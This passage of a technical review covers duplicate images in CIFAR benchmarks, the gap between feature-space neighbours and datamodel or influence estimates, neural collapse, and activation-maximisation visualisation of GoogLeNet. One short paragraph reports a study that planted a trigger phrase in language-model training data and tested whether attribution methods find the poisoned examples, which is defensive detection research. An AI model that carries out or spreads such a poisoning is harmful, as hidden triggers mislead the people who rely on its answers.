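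The annotator stopped after marking 20 pairs in a row as "different". This saved a lot of work but is weak evidence that no duplicates remained. If one in 20 of the next pairs were a duplicate, a run of 20 without any would still happen about 36 per cent of the time. The search also considered only one training image for each test image, so it could miss a real copy if a lookalike ranked first, and it could not find copies that the network placed far apart. Barz and Denzler did not estimate how many duplicates they had missed.

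Later searches found more. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports many near-duplicates still in ciFAIR-10 and suggests that checking only the single nearest neighbour may be the cause. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025) used several similarity measures together and raised the number of known duplicates in CIFAR-10 from 286 to 482, an increase of 68 per cent, compared with only about 4 per cent in CIFAR-100. If Whitton applied the same standard for what counts as a duplicate, the original search had found at most 59 per cent of the duplicates in CIFAR-10 and about 96 per cent of those in CIFAR-100. Whitton does not explain the difference, but it may arise because a network with only ten broad classes to separate can ignore more of the detail that distinguishes two frogs. Lookalikes and real copies would then be more mixed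 together in the ranking, and a run of 20 "different" pairs would come sooner.

The count also depends heavily on the definition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, found about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8 per cent. They inspected each test image's ten nearest neighbours by pixel distance and ten nearest by SSIM, and counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose. Their definition was different from Barz and Denzler's and their list of candidates was longer, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 286 and 800 is due to duplicates that Barz and Denzler missed. *Datamodels* (2022) used a still broader definition, images from the same scene, and reported roughly 10 per cent.

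*Training on Test Data* (Geier, 2019) applied the same method to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images from an online shop, and removed 5.98 per cent of the test images. Two garments that differed in one feature, such as buttons or pattern, could still count as very similar, so some of the removed images may have shown different products. This makes the percentage hard to compare with the CIFAR figures.

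ciFAIR still contains duplicates, but researchers continue to use it. For example, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses ciFAIR-100 in place of CIFAR-100.

### Features for removing duplicates in 2025 and 2026

Nearest-neighbour search is still a standard way to find duplicates, but many projects now take their features from a network built to recognise copies rather than from a classifier. A common choice is Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD, 2022). *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for pictures in digitised books that uses a ResNet-50 version of SSCD to turn each image into a vector of 512 numbers, scaled to length one.

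SSCD learns without class labels. Training brings the vectors of altered versions of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart, so photographs of two different oranges should have distant vectors. A second term in the training objective, entropy regularisation, spreads the vectors evenly through the space. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, note that this makes distances more comparable across the space, which a single threshold requires.

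In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used SSCD to remove duplicates from a collection for training image generators. They first used a perceptual hash, a short code for an image's coarse pattern, to remove copies that differed only in compression or scale. Such hashes fail on flipped or cropped copies, so the researchers then retrieved each image's 64 nearest neighbours by SSCD and treated any pair with a cosine above 0.75 as duplicates, which removed another 5.22 million images. SSCD's developers recommend this threshold because 90 per cent of the pairs above it in their test collection were real copies. Aubin and colleagues inspected samples of their pairs and found those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates.

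For very large collections, even finding the neighbours takes a lot of computation. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, sorted its images into 16,000 clusters by SSCD features and searched only within each cluster. This removed about 20 per cent of the images, though it can miss copies that fall into different clusters.

Projects that look for overlap between training and test images set the similarity threshold based on which mistake they would rather avoid. Wiedmann and colleagues chose a cosine similarity of 0.95 to limit false matches when they compared their training images with 66 benchmarks. They still kept the flagged images in the released collection, because a match does not prove that a test image has leaked. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports a search with a threshold of 0.8, which flagged 401 of the 558 test images in a Vietnamese captioning benchmark as near-duplicates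 of training images. That left 157 images, too few for a good test on their own.

Some projects instead use CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. The *ViCo* (2026) pipeline, which handles pictures of charts, first removes identical files, then close matches by perceptual hash, and finally any pair whose CLIP features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) compared CLIP with the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-152 classifier and with DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They altered 5,000 photographs and tried to find the originals among 31,783. All three networks found every original when given unaltered photographs. CLIP did better than the classifier on recoloured and pixelated images. DINOv2 handled colour changes best but did poorly on crops and rotations.

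Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP, partly because its features were already available for their largest collection. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, it produced almost no false matches but caught only 16 per cent of the altered copies. Its features still separated copies from other images well. About 98 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen altered copy had a higher cosine similarity with its original than a randomly chosen unrelated pair had. But most of the altered copies fell below a threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all the unrelated pairs.

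In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) checked for missed duplicates, a step the CIFAR search lacked. They first used features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to find candidate duplicates among about 16,600 photographs of skin conditions, and medical crowd workers judged the pairs. They then ranked all the remaining pairs by the features of a different network, an ImageNet classifier, and drew 150 at random from the 5,000 most similar. By majority vote, three experts judged 26 of these pairs to be duplicates. Nine were already known indirectly, because both images matched a third, but 17 were new. At that rate, the 5,000 pairs would contain more than 500 duplicates that the first search had missed. Another 300 pairs, chosen by perceptual hash and SSIM, contained none.

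## Feature-space neighbours compared with the training images that drive a prediction

Researchers sometimes explain a classifier's answer by showing the test image's nearest training images, implying that the network labels the picture "horse" because it learned from these horses. Distance in R(x) does not test this causal claim. A direct test is to remove some training images, retrain the network and check whether the answer changes. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) treats the resulting change in error as a natural ground truth for training data attribution, the field that traces predictions back to training images.

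A training image can resemble a test image without having much influence on its prediction. If the training set holds 300 nearly identical photographs of a white horse, removing the nearest one may change nothing, because the other 299 provide the same information. An influential image can also hurt the prediction. Training on a photograph of a deer in the same field may have made the network less likely to answer "horse", so removing it would increase the network's confidence in the correct answer. Distances have no sign, so a list of neighbours doesn't show which images helped and which hurt.

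### When similarity equals influence

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, worked out what kind of training would make feature similarity an exact measure of influence. Freeze every layer up to the penultimate one and let an image's score be w · R(x). Then take a single training step that raises the score of one training image x_k, whatever its label. The gradient of w · R(x_k) with respect to w is R(x_k), so the step adds η R(x_k) to w, and the score of a test image x changes by

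η R(x_k) · R(x).

Under these conditions, the training image with the largest dot product has the largest effect. If all the vectors have length one, that image is also the nearest neighbour.

Ordinary training uses the labels as well. For a softmax classifier, and leaving aside the constants b_c, one step on x_k changes the test image's score for class c by

η (y_c − p_c) R(x_k) · R(x),

where y_c is 1 if x_k has label c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the probability that the network currently gives class c for x_k. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.01. If it gives 0.2, the factor is 0.8. Two training images with the same label and the same similarity to the test image can therefore differ 80-fold in their effect. Real training also takes thousands of steps and changes the features along the way, so the final R(x) says little about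 how large an image's effect was earlier on.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2019) instead defines similarity as a kind of influence. Two images are similar if a small training step that changes the network's output for one also changes its output for the other. This measure compares gradients over all the weights, so it doesn't require choosing a layer, which Charpiat and colleagues consider arbitrary. But it describes one further step on a trained network, which might have turned out quite differently if it had been trained without the image.

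### Estimating a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues, in *Datamodels* (2022), measured the effect of training images by retraining on a very large scale. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts a network's output on one image from which training images were used:

g(S′) = θ₀ + Σ_i θ_i · 1[i ∈ S′].

Here S′ is a subset of the training set, and 1[i ∈ S′] is 1 if S′ includes image i and 0 otherwise. The output is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Each test image has its own datamodel, with one weight per training image, or 50,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

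Suppose there are only three training images, A, B and C, and θ₀ is zero. Training a network on each pair gives these margins on the test image:

| Training images | Margin |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | −0.1 |

Each margin is the sum of two weights. Each weight appears in two of the three rows, and the rows add up to 1.0, so the weights sum to 0.5. Subtracting each row from 0.5 gives the weight of the missing image, which is 0.6 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The predicted margin is 0.5 with all three images. Without A it falls to −0.1 and the network misclassifies the test image, while without B it rises to 0.7. If C were the nearest neighbour in R(x), the list of neighbours would start with an image that has little effect on the margin.

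The subsampling fraction, α, is the share of the training set in each subset, which is two thirds in this example. Real estimation needs many more networks, because two networks trained on the same images still end up with different margins. For α = 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then chose the datamodel weights that minimised the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many of the weights to zero. They used the same networks to fit all 60,000 datamodels, one for each image in the test and training sets.

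The choice of α, the fraction of the training images in each subset, affects which images get large weights. Suppose a training set has ten interchangeable images, any one of which is enough for a correct answer. With α = 0.5, all ten are missing from only about one subset in 1,000, so the datamodel gives them almost no weight. With α = 0.1, all ten are missing from 35 per cent of subsets, and the datamodel divides the group's effect among its members. In one case that Ilyas and colleagues show, the datamodel with α = 0.1 picked out a set of near-duplicates that the one with α = 0.5 missed. Whatever the value of α, a sum of separate weights cannot represent the fact that one image can substitute for another. Tailor and colleagues point out that additive scores can over-count near-duplicates for this reason.

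When tested on random halves of the training set not used in fitting, datamodels predicted margins that had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half. This figure makes datamodels look better than they are, because it pools all the test images, and knowing only which images are easy would produce a high correlation. When calculated separately for each test image, the rank correlation between the predictions of datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks and the margins of new networks averaged only 0.32.

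Much of that shortfall comes from noise in training. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated this noise for a similar ResNet on CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance between repeated runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance due to changing the subset. Even a perfect prediction of the average output would then correlate at only 1/√(1 + 3.43), or about 0.48, with a single run's output.

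### Removing the images and retraining

To compare neighbours with datamodels directly, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a given test image, retrained several networks, and checked whether the average margin had turned negative. The neighbour method ranked training images by Euclidean distance in the penultimate layer, and two other methods used gradient-based estimates of influence.

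For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough to change the prediction when datamodels chose them. With the best of the other methods, it took more than 600. Neighbours were of some use, since removing them lowered the margin more than removing the images chosen by influence functions, a standard approximation and one of the two gradient methods. But many of the images the prediction depended on were evidently not among the nearest neighbours.

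Averaging over more networks doesn't close the gap between distance in R(x) and datamodels. Datamodels draw on hundreds of thousands of networks, while the distance uses only one, so Ilyas and colleagues averaged the neighbour rankings of up to 1,000 networks. Removing the resulting neighbours had about the same effect as removing those from a single network. Using cosine distance also made little difference.

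### Satellite images with known locations

Besides the removal test, which measures influence, Ilyas and colleagues tested which method is better at finding training images of the same place as a test image. They used Functional Map of the World, a satellite-image dataset with 62 categories such as "port" and "arena". Their version had 21,404 training images and 3,138 test images, all from 2012. Every image had geographic coordinates, so they could tell whether two images showed the same place without judging by eye.

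For each chosen distance in miles, the comparison covered every test image that had a training image within that distance. About 20 per cent of test images have one within a quarter of a mile, and about 80 per cent within 2.6 miles. A method succeeded on a test image if it ranked the nearby training image among its top ten. Datamodels consistently succeeded on a larger share of the test images than distance in a network's representation did.

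This is good evidence that datamodel weights contain information about shared location that representation distances miss. It is weaker evidence about penultimate layers in general, because the networks in the study were poor classifiers. Trained on the full training set without ImageNet pretraining, they labelled only 33.8 per cent of test images correctly. A more accurate network might have had more useful neighbours. Poor accuracy may also have helped the datamodels, because if a network rarely labels an unfamiliar port correctly, having seen the same port in training should make an unusually large difference to the margin. At the larger distances, the test also counts pairs of images that may not show any of the same ground.

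### Same-scene pairs in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has no coordinates, so Ilyas and colleagues paid crowd workers to look for test images whose scene also appears in the training set. Workers saw each test image next to ten training images chosen by datamodel weight. The paper's main text describes these as the ten with the highest weights, while its appendix describes the five highest and the five lowest, and adds that nearly all the matches were among the top five. For roughly 10 per cent of test images, more than half of the nine annotators agreed on at least one match.

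That is over three times the 286 images, or 2.9 per cent, that Barz and Denzler had found, probably mainly because the workers used a broader definition of a match. Their instructions were to select exact copies, near-copies and any picture of what they believed to be the same object, even in a different pose or from another angle. Photographs of one car from the front and the side would therefore match, but Barz and Denzler would not have counted them as near-duplicates because they required both images to come from the same camera shot.

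The annotators also had up to ten chances to find a match for each test image instead of one. This helps them find real matches that a lookalike would otherwise have hidden, but it also makes it more likely that a majority will accept a false match. At 32 × 32 pixels, nobody can be sure that two red cars are the same car. Missed copies probably explain only part of the difference, since even Whitton's later and more thorough search raised the count only to 482.

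Ilyas and colleagues did not show annotators the nearest neighbours in R(x) for comparison. The CIFAR-10 study therefore shows that datamodels can find same-scene pairs, but the only evidence that they do this better than representation distance comes from the satellite images.

### Ten directions and neural collapse

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Ilyas and colleagues applied it to the CIFAR-10 representations of a ResNet-18, whose penultimate layer has 512 units. The first ten directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent according to the paper's appendix. They also applied it to datamodels, treating each image's 50,000 weights as a vector, and the first 500 directions accounted for only half of the variation.

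This is probably related to CIFAR-10 having ten classes. If all the images of a class had nearly the same representation, they would form ten tight clusters, whose centres differ along at most nine directions. Distances in R(x) would then mostly show whether two images belong to the same class, and would be much less useful for finding which images of horses are most alike.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this pattern in networks that continued training long after they had classified practically every training image correctly. The variation among representations splits into two parts,

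Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W,

where Σ_B is the variation of the class averages around the overall average, and Σ_W is the variation of individual images around the average of their class. As training went on, Σ_W shrank towards zero and the class averages moved to equal distances from one another. This is neural collapse. If it were complete, all 5,000 training horses in CIFAR-10 would have the same R(x), and a test image would be equally far from every one of them.

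The ResNet-18 had not collapsed completely. All the variation in Σ_B lies in the nine directions that separate the class averages, and the best ten directions must hold at least as much variation as those nine. If the best ten hold 90 per cent, then Σ_B accounts for at most 90 per cent, and at least 10 per cent must be variation within classes. (With the appendix's figure, at least 5 per cent.)

The usual training conditions do not favour full collapse either. Papyan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data, without augmentation. Ilyas and colleagues trained the networks behind their CIFAR-10 datamodels for 24 passes, with random shifts, mirroring and masking of patches. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within a standard amount of training on four datasets, two of images and two of text.

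The evidence better fits a partial version of the same process, in which training pulls the features of each class's images together but stops well before they shrink to a point. This leaves about as many strong directions in feature space as there are classes. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports that variation drops sharply after the tenth direction in networks for CIFAR-10 and after the hundredth in networks for CIFAR-100. The two datasets contain similar images, so the number of classes is the most likely cause of the difference.

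On harder tasks, the classes stay more spread out. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the ratio of within-class to between-class variation is around 0.0001 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore not apply to ImageNet networks.

A small share of the variation in a network's representations can still hold a lot of information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its representations formed five tight clusters. Within each cluster, the two original classes were still separate. They split every cluster in two with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the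 ten resulting groups. The classifier labelled more than 93 per cent of test images with the correct original class, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels.

Nearest-neighbour search can use this leftover structure because its ranking depends only on the order of the distances, even if they are all small. This may be why Barz and Denzler could find copies at all with a network trained on broad classes. But the differences Yang and colleagues recovered were as large as that between an aeroplane and a dog, so their result does not show that the details distinguishing one horse from another survive equally well.

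The high dimension of datamodels also calls for caution, because each of the 50,000 weights contains estimation error, and unrelated errors can spread variation over many meaningless directions. To test whether the directions were meaningful, Ilyas and colleagues took three of the first 50 and removed the training images with the largest weights in each. After retraining, margins fell on the test images that had scored highest along that direction but hardly changed on the test set as a whole. At least some directions past the tenth probably reflect how networks use their training data, but testing three directions is not enough to show that all 500 do.

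### What a datamodel costs and describes

Training each network on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. The 300,000 networks for α = 0.5 would have taken one processor about 59 days, even though the images are tiny and the network was built for speed. Across all four values of α, Ilyas and colleagues trained more than three million networks on CIFAR-10 alone. Looking up neighbours requires one trained network and a single pass over the images.

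*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes TRAK, a method that approximates a trained network as linear in its weights, compresses the gradients for each training image, and averages the resulting estimates over a small number of networks. According to the survey, TRAK's scores are comparable in quality to those of datamodels but require much less computation.

Even a perfect datamodel would predict only the average result of a training procedure over many random starting points, and networks trained on the same images can disagree about individual pictures. Datamodels are also fitted to networks trained on only part of the data. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 were right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.0 per cent for those trained on the full set. A datamodel gives no information about the units of any particular network, whereas neighbours in R(x) describe one layer of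 one network. The neighbours are therefore more relevant evidence of what that layer encodes.

The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training texts that a language model represents similarly to its output. The paper states that this measures similarity, and it does not claim that the retrieved texts influenced the output.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows which part of a training image mattered, which neither a distance nor a datamodel weight does. The method takes an influence score for a training image and a test image and computes how sensitive the score is to each pixel of the training image. In a training photograph that contained both a person and a dog, the region with the person mattered most when the test image showed a person, and the region with the dog mattered most when it showed a dog.

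### Feature similarity as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

The linear datamodeling score, a standard score for attribution methods, comes from the same framework as datamodels. To compute it, researchers retrain a network on many random subsets of the training set, use the attribution method to predict the output for each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

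Training noise makes low scores hard to interpret. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test with 100 retrained networks on CIFAR-10 and concludes that either the score is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual training images. Vary and colleagues estimate that a flawless method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and about 0.77 with five, so noise may partly explain the low scores. They also show how to estimate and correct for the noise, which gives the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

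Li and colleagues tested whether feature similarity could find wrong labels. They gave 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, trained a ResNet-18, and used each method to rank the training images by how much they appeared to harm predictions on a trusted set. Among the top 1 per cent of images ranked by representation similarity, 25 per cent had wrong labels, hardly more than the 19 per cent for random selection. For a method that compares gradients, the figure was between 84 and more than 99 per cent, depending on which output it tracked. Removing the top 10 per cent of images and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the best gradient-based ranking, but lowered it with the similarity ranking.

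This task puts similarity at a disadvantage because a dot product between representations does not use labels, and a picture of a cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat. The result confirms that the factor (y_c − p_c) matters, but a method that looked for images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours might have done much better.

Similarity in the features of CLIP, a separate network, is a common baseline for image generators. *GUDA* (2026) reports that this baseline can be competitive at ranking groups of training images by their effect on a generated picture, but is usually worse at identifying the most important group.

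The strongest results for similarity come from language models. In one comparison in *DATE-LM* (2025), using Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity scored 0.99 on the easier version of a detection task and 0.59 on the harder one, while the best gradient-based method scored 0.63 and 0.44. Representation similarity also outperformed a gradient method that needs more compute at choosing data for fine-tuning.

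Li and colleagues trained a language model on examples in which a trigger phrase led to a wrong answer in some contexts and was harmless in others. Representation similarity was again better than most of the gradient methods tested at finding the harmful examples, though its results varied widely between training runs. But it also selected harmless examples with the same trigger about twice as often as random selection did. These resembled the harmful examples but had not taught the model to give wrong answers.

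## How Olah and colleagues visualised the units of GoogLeNet

Activation maximisation needs only a trained network, because it creates the picture by gradient ascent, whereas neighbour lists and datamodels depend on a collection of photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it to make a picture for every channel in nine successive layers of GoogLeNet. Gradient ascent on its own mostly produces noise, so much of their procedure steers the search towards images that people can recognise. This steering also affects the pictures in ways that a viewer can easily mistake for properties of the unit.

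### Activation maximisation before 2017

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. For a unit with activation a(x), they searched for

x* = arg max a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ρ is the average length of the training images as vectors. The search started from random pixel values and rescaled the image to length ρ after every gradient step, until the activation had almost stopped rising.

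The search needs a limit, such as a cap of ρ on the image's norm. For a linear unit with activation w · x, doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so without a limit there is no maximum. With the cap, the best image is ρ w / ‖w‖, which is the unit's weights displayed as a picture. Researchers already viewed first-layer weights as pictures. Activation maximisation extends the idea to deeper layers, where no single set of weights connects a unit to the pixels.

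Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They ran each search from nine random starts, most of which led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could have many separate peaks. When they tested each finished pattern on the other units too, it mostly activated the unit it came from. On 20 × 20 patches, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

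Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each class c they maximised

z_c(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where z_c is the class's logit and λ sets the strength of a penalty that replaces the fixed length. They started from the average training image. The results showed recognisable pieces of the object, often from several angles in the same picture.

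### Choosing what to maximise

The same search works for any quantity that has a gradient. The notation a_n[x, y, k] denotes the activation of channel k in layer n at position (x, y).

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | a_n[x, y, k] |
| A channel | Σ_{x,y} a_n[x, y, k] |
| A direction v in a layer | Σ_{x,y,k} v_k a_n[x, y, k] |
| A whole layer ("DeepDream") | Σ_{x,y,k} a_n[x, y, k]² |
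| A class, by its logit | z_c |
| A class, by its probability | exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) |

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. A channel applies its filter everywhere, so these pictures fill up with copies of whatever the channel responds to. When the objective is a single neuron, only part of the image has much effect on it, but the picture doesn't show which part. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) addresses this by making the pixels partly transparent, putting a new random background behind them at every optimisation step, and rewarding transparency. Regions that hardly affect the neuron then fade away.

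The DeepDream objective squares each activation. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so units that already respond strongly get the largest boost, and the search exaggerates the features the layer has begun to detect.

For classes, Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit because the probability can rise merely through a fall in the other logits. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but they thought that the probability might simply be harder to climb. Its gradient is

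∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j).

With 1,000 classes and a starting image of random noise, p_c might be about 0.001, which makes the first steps tiny. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recommend maximising log p_c instead and report that it works well. Its gradient is the bracket without the factor p_c. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent change and saw no improvement. The regulariser may explain the difference. The favourable results came from searches with a learned image model, and Olah and colleagues agree that a strong model of that kind makes probabilities usable.

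Maximising a logit also has a drawback. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the logit for "impala", a similar antelope, and may even raise it more than the hartebeest logit. The image may then show what the two animals share rather than what distinguishes the hartebeest.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Any image is a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies are broad changes in brightness or colour and the high frequencies are fine detail. Ordinary photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but the gradient-ascent update does not favour such images. When Olah and colleagues ran gradient ascent on GoogLeNet without a regulariser, they got a dense, fine-grained static that activated the unit strongly. This static arises in much the same way as adversarial examples. After a long run, some of the pattern that the unit detects in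 photographs also tended to appear, but the static dominated.

The network's layout adds to the problem. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces part of the noise to filters that skip positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers the pixels along a row alternately once and twice. In two dimensions it covers each pixel one, two or four times, so even with equal weights some pixels receive four times the gradient of others nearby, in a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a small group of activations, makes the gradient even more uneven because it passes the whole gradient back to the location of the largest value and none to the rest.

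Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, later measured this in a ResNet-50. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network followed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling gave a clearly different result, so much of the effect comes from the architecture. They also found that removing the gradient's high frequencies barely reduced how well it predicted the effect of small changes to an image. The high frequencies can still do harm in activation maximisation, because the search changes the image in exactly the directions where they matter.

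The noise correctly reflects how sensitive the unit is to each pixel. If one pixel's gradient is four times its neighbour's, a small change to that pixel affects the activation four times as much. A complete account of what activates the unit would therefore include images full of static. Researchers use a regulariser to exclude these images from the search because they want to know how the network behaves on photographs.

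### Three families of regulariser

With a regulariser R(x), the search maximises a(x) − R(x), and the update becomes

x ← x + η₁ ∇a(x) − η₂ ∇R(x).

Nguyen and colleagues interpret R as an assumption about which images are likely, with −R(x) as the log probability of the image x. The penalty λ‖x‖², for example, corresponds to assuming that each pixel independently follows a bell curve around its average. In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels are usually similar rather than independent, so researchers tried many other penalties.

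**Frequency penalties** directly suppress fine detail. One method, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another blurs the image slightly at every step, which weakens higher frequencies more than lower ones. Both methods also weaken sharp edges, which depend on high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image while preserving edges, reduces this side effect somewhat.

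A small example shows how such a penalty can mislead. Suppose a linear unit has weight 3 on a low-frequency pattern and weight 4 on a high-frequency one. An image that contains them with amplitudes a and b activates the unit by 3a + 4b. If the penalty is 1 times the squared amplitude for the low frequency and 4 times for the high one, the search maximises

3a + 4b − a² − 4b².

Setting the derivatives, 3 − 2a and 4 − 8b, to zero gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The low-frequency pattern is therefore three times as strong as the high-frequency one in the finished picture, although the unit responds more to the high-frequency pattern. If the image's length had been fixed, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, the amplitudes would have been in the ratio 3 to 4. Someone who knew the penalties could calculate a linear unit's weights from the picture, but no such simple correction exists for a unit deep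 in a network.

**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step. The search then favours images that activate the unit on average over all these versions:

E_τ[a(τ(x))],

where τ is a randomly chosen transformation. Odena and colleagues explain why small shifts, known as jitter, help against checkerboards. The checkerboard in the gradient stays fixed to the network's grid. If the image moves by one pixel, the pixels that got a large push on one step get a smaller push on the next, and over many steps much of the pattern cancels out. A real shape survives, because a channel applies the same filter at every position.

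Transformations also bias the result. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels, so fine stripes at that distance cannot stay aligned from one step to the next. A unit that depends on exact alignment will produce a weaker or coarser pattern than it would without the rotations.

**Learned image models** go furthest towards realistic pictures. Even with the simpler regularisers, an image made for "bell pepper" tends to contain scattered pieces of shiny green skin rather than one whole pepper. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) instead searches among the outputs of a generator, a network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code h, not the pixels:

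h* = arg max a(G(h)) − R(h),

where G(h) is the generator's image. The code has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the pixels, and changing one of them alters many pixels in a coordinated way. The results look almost like photographs.

The realism of the pictures makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the classifier or the generator. If a picture contains a whole pepper, the classifier may respond to whole peppers, or it may respond to green skin while the generator supplies the rest. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on photographs whose colour channels they had swapped. The generator still produced pictures in the swapped colours, so it had not simply imposed the colours of ordinary photographs. The test doesn't settle the question for shape, where the generator can add much more.

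Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on one scale, by how strongly they regularise the search. With no regulariser, the search finds adversarial noise. The strictest regulariser would allow only real photographs, so the search would find dataset examples. Stronger regularisation makes the pictures more relevant to ordinary use of the network, but it brings in more of the coincidences found in photographs.

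### The search in a colour-decorrelated Fourier basis

The main technical advance in *Feature Visualization* was to change the coordinates of the search. Instead of adjusting pixel values, Olah and colleagues adjusted a vector z from which they computed the image as x = Az, where A is a fixed matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇g(x), and a step of size η in z changes the image by

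x ← x + η AAᵀ ∇g(x).

The new coordinates therefore have the same effect as multiplying the pixel gradient by AAᵀ, which is called preconditioning.

Their A combines two operations. One is an inverse Fourier transform, which builds the image from waves, each scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. Photographs contain little fine detail, so this scaling makes the high frequencies change slowly.

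The other operation mixes the colours. A pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, and Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images. If every pair of colours had a correlation of 0.9, overall brightness would have a variance of 2.8 and colour balance a variance of 0.1. For the same gradient, the search would then move 28 times as far in brightness as in colour balance, which discourages garish colours.

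Because A is invertible, the gradient with respect to z is zero exactly where the gradient with respect to x is zero. The peaks are therefore the same images as before, but the search takes a different path towards them. The linear unit with weights 3 and 4 shows the effect when the search is run with the same penalties, from zero and with a step size of 0.1, first in the original coordinates and then in ones where the high-frequency amplitude is b = z_b / 4.

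| Steps | Low, original | High, original | Low, scaled | High, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Both searches end at 1.5 and 0.5. After ten steps, though, the scaled search has produced less than half as much of the high-frequency pattern.

A unit in a real network has many peaks, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that new coordinates also change which of them the search is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The pictures kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, so the search had not converged. With every other regulariser switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce the noise. These observations are compatible because a search that stops early,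 like the one in the table at step 10, gives a picture with less fine detail than the peak has, just as a stronger penalty would.

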